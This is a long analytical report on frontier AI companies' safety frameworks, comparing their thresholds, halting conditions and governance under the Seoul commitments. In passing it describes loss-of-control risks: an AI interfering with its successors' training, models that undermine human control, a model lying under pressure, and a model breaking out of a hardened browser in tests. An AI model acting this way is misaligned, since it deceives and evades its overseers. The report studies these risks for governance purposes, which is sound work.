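# Do the Shared Elements of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Show Settled Practice?

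## What frontier safety frameworks are and what would make a practice settled

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company describes how it will assess its most capable models for severe risks and reduce the risks it finds. These policies are published by frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of general capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The documents have different names, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies also revise them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026.

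Frameworks cover only a few dangers, all of them extreme. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve frameworks. Three threats appear in them more often than any others. One is help with biological weapons, which many developers group with chemical ones. A model might give an amateur guidance that otherwise only a specialist could supply. Another is cyberattack, where a model finds and exploits flaws in software or lets an attacker automate the work. The third, automated AI research, is the least direct. A model that can do the job of AI researchers might speed up progress so much that, in Anthropic's view, all the other threats would develop very quickly too. Several developers add loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by interfering with the training of its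 successors.

The list of risks that frameworks cover is deliberately short. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that many developers already have broad risk policies, and that frameworks are for the risks that conventional risk management may not handle. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to shape, observes that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less emphasis as a result.

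### From threat model to decision

Under a framework, if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability, the developer applies certain safeguards before going further. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) clearly sets out the steps, which run from a threat model through evaluation, threshold and safeguard to a decision. Suppose, for example, that a developer has just trained a model, Model A, that is much better at biology than anything the company has released.

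The developer begins with a threat model, a plausible account of how the AI model could lead to catastrophe. Here it might be that someone with an undergraduate science degree wants to grow and release a known pathogen and can find the published papers, but fails because they have no expert to ask when the experiments go wrong. The threat model determines what the developer tests for. Google traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then identifies the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to help someone follow them.

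The developer then evaluates Model A, perhaps by asking it questions written by biologists, or by running a trial in which one group of novices plans laboratory work with the model's help and another group plans it without. Such tests can easily understate what a model can do. If Model A has learned to refuse questions about pathogens, it will score badly even if it knows the answers, and an attacker who gets around the refusals will have a far more capable assistant than the testers saw. Developers therefore try to bring out a model's full abilities, which they call elicitation. Google's evaluators, for example, aim to give the model the supporting software and computing power that a real user might add.

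The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain weapons of these kinds that could do catastrophic damage, and to use them. No test score translates directly into "significantly help", so somebody has to judge whether a model has reached the threshold, and developers often do so before the evidence is conclusive. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon, although nobody had shown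 that they would. Suppose Model A is in the same position.

The developer now needs two kinds of safeguard. Deployment mitigations apply to the model in use: refusal training, filters on questions and answers, account monitoring, and restricted access to the most sensitive abilities. Model-weight security protects the trained model's numerical parameters. The developer needs both because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without filters and train the refusals away.

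Finally, the developer tests the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and decides whether to proceed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases. If testers keep getting dangerous answers out of Model A, a halting condition may apply, which is a stated circumstance in which the developer will stop deploying or developing a model. Google's framework also has a marginal-risk clause, which allows the company to consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few mitigations, releasing one more probably adds little risk. A developer with such a clause could withhold Model A one year and release it the next on the same test results, because a competitor had meanwhile released an equally capable model with weaker protections.

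In the summer of 2026, OpenAI followed a similar sequence with a real model, Astra. Under the company's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra and was pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, OpenAI had firmer evidence from expert-led tests, in which Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the machine underneath. *Path to Astra* (2026) therefore places the model at Critical, but also records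 the judgement that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later and summarised the evidence in its *Safety overview* (2026).

So at least one company has put the chain into practice, though the chain leaves a lot to the company's discretion. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the model's cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, and other layers of protection back up the refusals. But the standard for release is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase that sets no minimum refusal rate.

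### What companies promised in Seoul

The first frameworks appeared in 2023, but most of the current ones followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies had each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

AGORA's archive copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs on what the companies would do. They would assess risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose them. They would also describe how safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds. If a model met or exceeded a threshold, they would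 follow a process set in advance, and "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy the model. The remaining paragraphs cover continued investment in these methods, internal responsibility, transparency, and the role of governments and other outsiders in checking the work.

The Commitments contain no actual threshold, no required test and no standard that a safeguard must reach. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. They may also withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. A company could therefore keep the promise by publishing a document with roughly the expected parts and deciding for itself what to put in them. Documents written to this request can be expected to have similar outlines.

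Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework: ten of the original sixteen, plus the chipmaker Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories with nothing published, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. METR does not count IBM's summary of its existing governance practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices. By mid-2026, little had changed at the companies without frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety, found no published framework at Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. It also found none at Alibaba or DeepSeek, which are not signatories.

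A claim that "most frameworks" contain some element describes only the companies that chose to write a framework, and some capable developers have not.

### Agreement on headings, on content and on conduct

METR found the same handful of elements in most of the twelve documents. This convergence needs explaining, but "convergence" can mean several things that are easy to confuse.

Halting conditions show how agreement in headings, content and conduct can differ. Two frameworks agree in headings if both contain a passage about when the developer will stop. They agree in content if those passages would require both companies to stop in the same circumstances. The companies agree in conduct if both actually stop when those circumstances arise. Agreement in headings is easy to reach and does not imply the other two. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even while a model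 is still in development, whatever the plans for release. One of Anthropic's commitments to delay, in its policy of July 2026, applies only where the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. A table of common elements might well show halting conditions for both companies, but in a close race that Anthropic commitment would no longer apply, while OpenAI's requirement would, at least on paper.

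In this report, a practice is *settled* if developers have specified it, they generally follow it, and evidence shows that it works.

A practice is specified if an outsider who knew the facts could tell whether a company had complied. "We will apply appropriate filters to Model A" is too vague to meet this standard, but "We will not release Model A until an independent team has attacked its filters for a thousand hours without finding a general way round them" meets it. The Seoul signatories accepted something close to this standard for thresholds when they agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Many frameworks seem to fall short. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the same twelve companies' documents, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would decide or to determine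 whether it had kept them.

A test of whether developers follow a practice must include times when following it goes against their interests. If a company has never had a reason to delay a release, the fact that it hasn't broken a promise to delay is little evidence that it would keep one. External assessments of compliance also remain limited, according to Bengio and colleagues, partly because most frameworks are recent and partly because no standardised external audit exists.

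Evidence that a practice works is the hardest to get because the harms are rare and extreme. The frameworks also should not be credited with preventing catastrophes that earlier models were too weak to cause. Researchers can attack the safeguards, repeat the evaluations with better elicitation, and study near misses. Based on the evidence available in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the effectiveness of frameworks uncertain.

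Agreement between companies helps with some of these tests more than others. Shared headings settle none of them. Shared content helps with specification if it is precise, and shared conduct is direct evidence that companies follow the practice. But even perfect agreement in conduct would not establish that a practice works, because twelve companies can all follow the same ineffective practice. Agreement could be indirect evidence of effectiveness if each company had examined the problem and reached the same answer for good reasons.

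There are three main explanations for why the frameworks share elements. Companies facing the same problem may have reached the same sound answers through reasoning or experience. They may instead have copied one another or relied on the same few authors and advisers, in which case the twelve documents reflect far fewer than twelve independent judgments. Or the shared elements may be only the minimum that every company would accept, after each had kept out whatever it found too burdensome. All three explanations can be true at once, of different elements or even of the same one.

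The choice between them used to be mostly academic, but laws now refer to the frameworks. California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices line up with both. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, found that the most demanding US state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law and could serve as a model for federal legislation.

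A legislature might go further and make the common elements a legal minimum for every covered developer, whatever its own framework contains. If the elements are sound practice, the law would bring lagging developers up to a standard that works. If companies mostly copied them, it would turn a few people's early guesses into legal requirements. If they are only what every firm would accept, companies that already have frameworks could truthfully say they comply while doing almost nothing new.

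## What the published frameworks share and where they differ

The usual evidence for convergence is a count of how many frameworks contain each element. In December 2025, METR checked the twelve frameworks published by then for nine elements and listed which companies' frameworks contained each one.

| Element | What METR looked for | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against unauthorised use of dangerous abilities | 12 | None |
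| Accountability | Intentions to set up internal and external oversight | 12 | None |
| Update policy | Intentions to revise the framework periodically | 12 | None |
| Model-weight security | Measures to keep unauthorised people from the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Commitments to stop deploying if dangerous abilities arrive before safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
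| Evaluation frequency | Concrete timelines for testing | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | Commitments to stop developing in the same circumstances | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation | Intentions to test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

METR looked for nine elements in each of twelve frameworks and found 89 of a possible 108. A few companies account for nearly all the gaps. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 (an AI company in Abu Dhabi) have all nine elements, so half of the companies agree completely on headings. Amazon's has eight. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has the fewest, with four, and those of Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Naver have five each.

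The list's origin probably makes the frameworks look a little more alike than they are. METR first made the comparison in August 2024, when it had only three policies to study, and most of the elements in the table come from what those three had in common. The list therefore shows where a newer framework lacks something the early ones had, but leaves out anything that only the newer ones contain.

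### What "present" means

Three of the nine elements (accountability, updates and full elicitation) require only a stated intention. This must be part of why accountability and updates appear in all twelve frameworks, since a company can meet both definitions by writing that it plans to oversee its own work and revise the document. It can't be the whole reason, because full elicitation is the rarest element in the table. Its absence also affects how much the other counts mean. Magic and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, both have capability thresholds but no stated intention to bring out a model's full abilities, and a model can easily stay below a threshold if the testers don't try hard.

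METR's count also gives the same credit to very different provisions. Anthropic and Google each get one mark for accountability. Anthropic now lists eight governance measures, including a way for staff to report breaches anonymously and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own main procedures. The governance section of Google's framework is one paragraph, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures but names no responsible officer or outside reviewer.

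Capability thresholds vary even more. Most companies describe an ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. In the excerpts that METR quotes, xAI instead requires the model to answer fewer than one in twenty of an internal set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. A model could know everything a weapon-maker needs and still meet this limit by refusing. For loss of control, xAI's limit is a lying rate below 50% on a test of honesty under pressure. These thresholds are the easiest in the collection for an outsider to check, so on specification alone xAI does better than most of its competitors. But a company can choose any number, and it is hard to see why a model that lies 49% of the time should count as acceptable. Magic published "illustrative" capability levels and promised to develop detailed tests before it deployed frontier coding models.

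METR warns that "each policy is unique and reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management". Unlike the ratings organisation SaferAI, it does not try to score the provisions. The count is good evidence that the frameworks agree on headings, but one has to read the provisions to see whether they agree on content.

### Which dangers the frameworks cover

METR also lists the threats in each framework. The table below sorts its entries by type. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

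| Company | Weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN | Yes | Yes | – |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | – |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Harmful manipulation, misalignment |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | Yes | Autonomous replication |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Other advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Yes | – |
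| Meta | Biological and chemical | Yes | – | – |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | – | – |
| xAI | CBRN | Yes | – | Loss of control |
| Nvidia | CBRN | Yes | – | Manipulation, large-scale unlawful discrimination |
| Naver | Biochemical, as an example of misuse | – | – | Loss of control |
| Cohere | – | Malware | – | Child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs, insecure code |

Eleven of the twelve companies name biological or chemical weapons in some form, and ten clearly name cyberattack. Only six treat automated AI research as a threat. Meta says evaluators should take it into account because it might strengthen a model's other abilities, but does not treat it as a threat in itself. Cohere's list has little in common with the others. It covers problems that a business customer might have even with a model that is not near the frontier.

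This table can list a framework as covering a threat even if the framework sets no threshold for it. METR counts Anthropic's framework as covering cyberattack because the version METR read, from May 2025, listed "Cyber Operations" among the abilities that needed investigation. Anthropic had not yet decided what level of cyber ability would be too dangerous or what safeguards it would then apply.

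### One model, several cyber thresholds

The three best-known developers disagree more plainly about cyberattack than about any other major threat. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the developers' wording in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Google and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks since the versions compared there, but neither has changed the position shown here.

| Company and level | What the model must do to reach it | What evaluators have to establish |
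|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model's abilities |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | The model's abilities |
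| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The extra harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No threshold | – |

Suppose a developer has just finished Model B, which can search widely used software for unknown flaws and write working attacks on them without supervision. Under OpenAI's wording, Model B is at least High because it automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Evaluators can establish in a laboratory that it does so.

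Google's evaluators would also have to consider the outside world. The expected harm from a type of attack is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from a success. For illustration, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If Model B doubles the success rate and nothing else changes, it adds another $100 million a year. If it also attracts new criminals, raising the number of attempts to 10,000, it adds $1.9 billion. If software companies use Model B to find and repair the flaws first, it may add no harm.

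Two careful evaluators could therefore agree about everything Model B can do and still disagree about whether it has crossed Google's threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same ability can put a model at High for OpenAI while it is still below Google's level. They base their proposed common cyber threshold on test results, and use a calculation of this kind only to show why crossing it matters.

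In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Evaluators tested both on a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. No earlier model in the comparison had completed it. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, started a trusted access programme and published its results. Anterola and colleagues judged that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

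Ten attempts is a small sample, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates, roughly 3–56% and 26–88%, overlap a good deal. The test is therefore only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the better attacker. It is much stronger evidence that both models could complete the task, which is all the comparison needs. The case shows that the two frameworks would have permitted different things, but not how careful Anthropic was in practice. Anthropic describes its policy as only one part of its approach to safety, and a company can restrict a model without having promised to.

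The frameworks also differ in what follows once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's Critical level, which OpenAI first applied to Astra, requires safeguards during development. Google has only one cyber level, which a model like Astra would presumably reach. At that level Google recommends a security standard it calls "2+", which is the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google considered stricter security but decided that the harm to innovation would probably outweigh the benefit, partly because automated defences might limit the damage if somebody stole the model. Google also requires its safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, so they need not be in place while staff use the model or continue to develop it.

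The other companies set their thresholds around different attackers. In METR's excerpts, Amazon's threshold concerns a model that could help a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, discover valuable new flaws. Magic's framework includes a model that cuts a malicious expert's costs at least tenfold. Meta describes the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network for much less than the same service costs on the black market. xAI had no comparable cyber threshold and relied on its basic refusal policy, because outside tests had placed its models below a human professional. A model that cut malicious experts' costs tenfold but was of little use to anyone else would cross Magic's threshold long before Amazon's.

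### Biological weapons and automated research

The three companies are much closer on biological weapons, at least at the lower level. Anthropic's threshold refers to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's High level refers to "novice" actors, meaning much the same people, and both thresholds concern known weapons. Google refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Anterola and colleagues conclude that the three share a general meaning. This is probably the best example of agreement on content in any of the frameworks. However, Google's wording describes resources, not skill, so it covers a group with modest funds and no scientific training. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds don't cover such a group, because both assume a basic technical background.

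The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as the technology improves. Amazon asks whether the model adds something beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". If existing tools include other companies' public models, Amazon's threshold rises whenever a competitor releases a better model. It would then work rather like a marginal-risk clause, although it isn't labeled as one.

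Companies have already applied these thresholds. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High later that year without definitive evidence that it met that threshold. In November 2025, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Google's threshold. Because the companies ran different tests on different models, these decisions can't show whether their standards differ.

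The frameworks are much less similar at the upper level. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, as quoted by METR, either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or by completing the whole process of engineering or making a "regulated or novel" biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's upper threshold covers only novel weapons, and a model reaches it when it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that could operate an automated laboratory and make a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish would be Critical for OpenAI. It would cross Anthropic's lower threshold but might not cross the upper one, because the pathogen isn't new. Google has no higher level for biological weapons.

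Anthropic adopted the current wording of its upper threshold only in May 2026. The previous wording covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons with consequences far beyond those of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues recount that in April, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that many existing models already met a literal reading of this description. It argued that such a literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and said it would probably change the wording. The change may well have been a sensible repair to a badly drafted sentence, but an outsider relying on the old text would have concluded that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic concluded that they had not. A threshold that its own author has to reinterpret is not yet specified as clearly as settled practice requires.

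For automated AI research, two of the companies give numerical thresholds, and they differ. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets the threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and that further acceleration seems likely. If AI tripled the pace of progress, that could meet Anthropic's threshold but would fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold test. Google's threshold is that progress has accelerated "substantially" from historical rates, which could mean a doubling or a fivefold increase.

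### Which counts have changed since December 2025

METR's figures describe the frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Anthropic and Google have since published new versions, and OpenAI has added a second document.

| Company | Version METR counted | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Rewritten as 3.0 in February; four further revisions, up to 3.4 in July |
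| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1 in April |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Separate Frontier Governance Framework in May; the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August |

Google's revision does not change any of the counts. It mainly adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which sit below the existing thresholds and cover significant rather than severe harm. One is for CBRN weapons, and another is for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google could not rule out their undermining human control. There is none for cyberattack. Google still qualifies for METR's list of companies with conditions for halting development, but only barely. Further development of a model that has crossed a misuse threshold depends on the security of its weights, but Google can accept its existing security as adequate,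 for example if it matches what others apply to similar models.

On paper, OpenAI now covers more of METR's threats than it did, but it has added few new thresholds for them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European law, has four categories of risk, where the older framework tracks three. The new categories are harmful manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI describes much of its approach to both as exploratory. The weapons category, which covered biological and chemical threats, now also covers radiological and nuclear ones. However, its two upper tiers mention only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

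OpenAI still based its decisions about Astra on its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and applied the same definition of Critical that METR had quoted. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was preparing a new version. OpenAI's entries in METR's table therefore apply to the April 2025 version and may not apply to its replacement.

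Anthropic's rewrite of its policy changes the counts. The version that METR read began with a commitment, first made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This commitment did not depend on what anyone else did. In the version 3 series, Anthropic separates what it plans to do as a company from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

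Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. One applies when Anthropic has a clear lead. The other applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until it had matched their safety. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger either promise, though Anthropic plans to keep at least its current protections on such a model and might still choose to delay.

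METR defines a halting condition as a commitment to stop if dangerous abilities arrive before adequate safeguards. The definition contains no exception for what competitors are doing. A lenient reader could leave Anthropic on both lists because its framework still has a passage about delay, but Anthropic no longer meets the definition as written. That reduces the count for halting deployment from nine to eight, and for halting development from eight to seven.

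The count for elicitation probably also falls from seven to six. Anthropic's 2024 policy required testers to match the effort they would expect from potential adversaries. In the current policy, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but does not mention bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic still counts under evaluation frequency, though it now mostly schedules reporting. The 2024 policy called for comprehensive testing after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements. The current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

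METR's list of the threats Anthropic's framework covers is also out of date. The current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. They no longer cover nuclear and radiological weapons or cyberattacks, which Anthropic had promised in 2025 to investigate with the aim of setting a threshold later.

These corrections concern three companies. METR's figures for the other nine date from December 2025, and any company that has revised its framework since then may have added or dropped an element. The changes at Anthropic are a reason to take that possibility seriously, because Anthropic published the first framework and had one of the six complete sets of elements before the changes.

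## The view that agreement reflects sound practice

Companies that publish frameworks tend to see the overlap between their frameworks as a good sign. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the twelve frameworks then available demonstrated "a growing industry consensus on responsible development practices". The Forum is not neutral, because its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all have their own frameworks, but there is a serious argument for its claim.

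The argument for this view starts from how different the companies are. Anthropic and OpenAI depend mainly on their models, while Google, Microsoft and Meta develop frontier AI alongside many other products, and Nvidia sells chips. Most of their frameworks share the same main elements, even though such different companies might be expected to disagree about what a safety policy should contain. Perhaps they agree because they face the same problem and it has only a few workable answers. This inference is weaker if the companies are not independent of one another.

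The commitments can also hurt a company's business. A company that withholds a finished model loses sales while its competitors keep selling. Filters turn away paying customers with legitimate questions, and strict security slows down a company's own researchers. Anthropic says it meant its original policy to constrain it in this way, as an "internal forcing function" that would make safeguards a condition of launching a model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted such burdens before the evidence was conclusive, OpenAI when it paused some of its work on Astra and Anthropic when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

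However, the companies never bound themselves completely. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity about Anthropic's rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Anthropic had also always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable system without comparable protections, but it must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These promises still count for more than promises that require nothing of a company. But the argument that the commitments are a burden to the companies works best for halting conditions, and fewer frameworks contain those than contain an update policy, which requires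 almost nothing.

### The industry's reasons for its choices

If the companies reasoned their way to the same elements, they should be able to explain the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) does this for the choice of risks. Frameworks, it argues, are most useful for risks with four features:

- The model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.
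- The harm would be severe and widespread, for example many deaths or tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is an unlikely one.
- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, so that developers might not have time to react.

An engineered pandemic has all four features. Mass unemployment could cost more than any cyberattack, but it would probably lack the fourth feature, because governments could see it developing and respond.

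The fourth feature does much to keep the list short. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and judged each more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, over a period that MIT Sloan gives as 2025 to 2030. If the experts are even roughly right, severity and credibility would not narrow the list to the Forum's three domains (weapons, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour), though speed and irreversibility might. But choosing risks on those grounds is a decision about what frameworks are for, and other catastrophic risks then need some other policy.

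The companies' reasons for using capability thresholds are stronger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares them with two main alternatives. A compute threshold applies to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Computing power is easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less of it, and some large models have only harmless abilities. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. It would be the most informative, and aviation has used it successfully, but the Forum thinks nobody can yet estimate the risks from frontier AI reliably enough.

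Arithmetic supports the Forum here. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Nobody could test a new aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and systems they understand well. AI developers have no comparable failure rates, and a clean record can't replace them. If the yearly probability of catastrophe is *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the highest yearly risk consistent with *n* safe years at 95% confidence. To show from experience alone that a model's risk was below one in 10,000 a year, a developer would need about 30,000 years of safe operation.

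Capability thresholds avoid this problem because testers can measure what a model can do today. The Forum calls them a compromise, since ability is only an indirect guide to risk. This reasoning is probably the best support for the sound-practice view, because any careful company could work through the same options and make the same choice. However, it explains only why a company would use capability thresholds, not where it would set them.

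It also has to choose between a fixed baseline, like OpenAI's, and a moving one, like Amazon's. The Forum sees a drawback in each. A fixed baseline puts a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving one allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each new model makes one kind of attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. No single release looks alarming, but after fifteen releases the success rate has doubled. The Forum treats the choice as an open question.

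The industry's most ambitious claim to agreement on content concerns cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that frameworks typically use versions of two thresholds. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. But this consensus is not very firm. The Forum acknowledges that companies have not agreed on what "significant" help means, or on what level of security makes a target well defended. Its table of thresholds also includes Anthropic's "Cyber Operations" entry, although Anthropic had not set a threshold for cyberattacks.

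### How the frameworks compare with older standards

Industries such as medical devices and aviation have managed dangerous products for decades. If the AI companies had arrived at similar methods, this would be some evidence that they were on the right track. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, looked for such similarities. They compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The main ones were ISO 31000, a general standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. They also used ISO 14971, for medical devices, and ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of standards on safety. The comparison follows the stages of risk management:

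| Stage | What both contain | What most frameworks leave out or unclear | What some frameworks add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | Responsible people or committees, and regular updates | Whether those responsible have enough resources | Channels for reporting incidents, and stress tests by outsiders |
| Risk criteria | Criteria for deciding when to act | Reasons for each threshold, and its link to likelihood and severity | Separate thresholds for each danger |
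| Risk identification | A concern with foreseeable harm | The definition of risk, and the limits of current knowledge | A ready-made list of extreme risks |
| Risk analysis | A study of the danger before any decision | How test results translate into real-world risk | Quick tests that trigger deeper ones |
| Risk evaluation | A comparison of results with the criteria | What information decision-makers use, and how | Specific outcomes, such as "stop development" |
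| Risk treatment | Measures to reduce the risk | How the company will carry out the measures | Misuse filters and staged release |

Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the standards and the frameworks could each be improved by borrowing from the other. The standards have a mature structure, but they are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. The frameworks are more concrete and quicker to change, but they leave basic questions unanswered.

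Does the match validate the frameworks? Only a little, I think it is fair to say for three reasons.

Ziosi and colleagues picked five of the most established frameworks, and all five had every element in METR's count. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about companies such as Cohere or Naver, whose frameworks have the most gaps.

Another is that the general outline is easy to match, because almost any risk policy includes steps for finding dangers, judging how serious they are and acting on them. This is again agreement on headings, this time between the frameworks and older documents.

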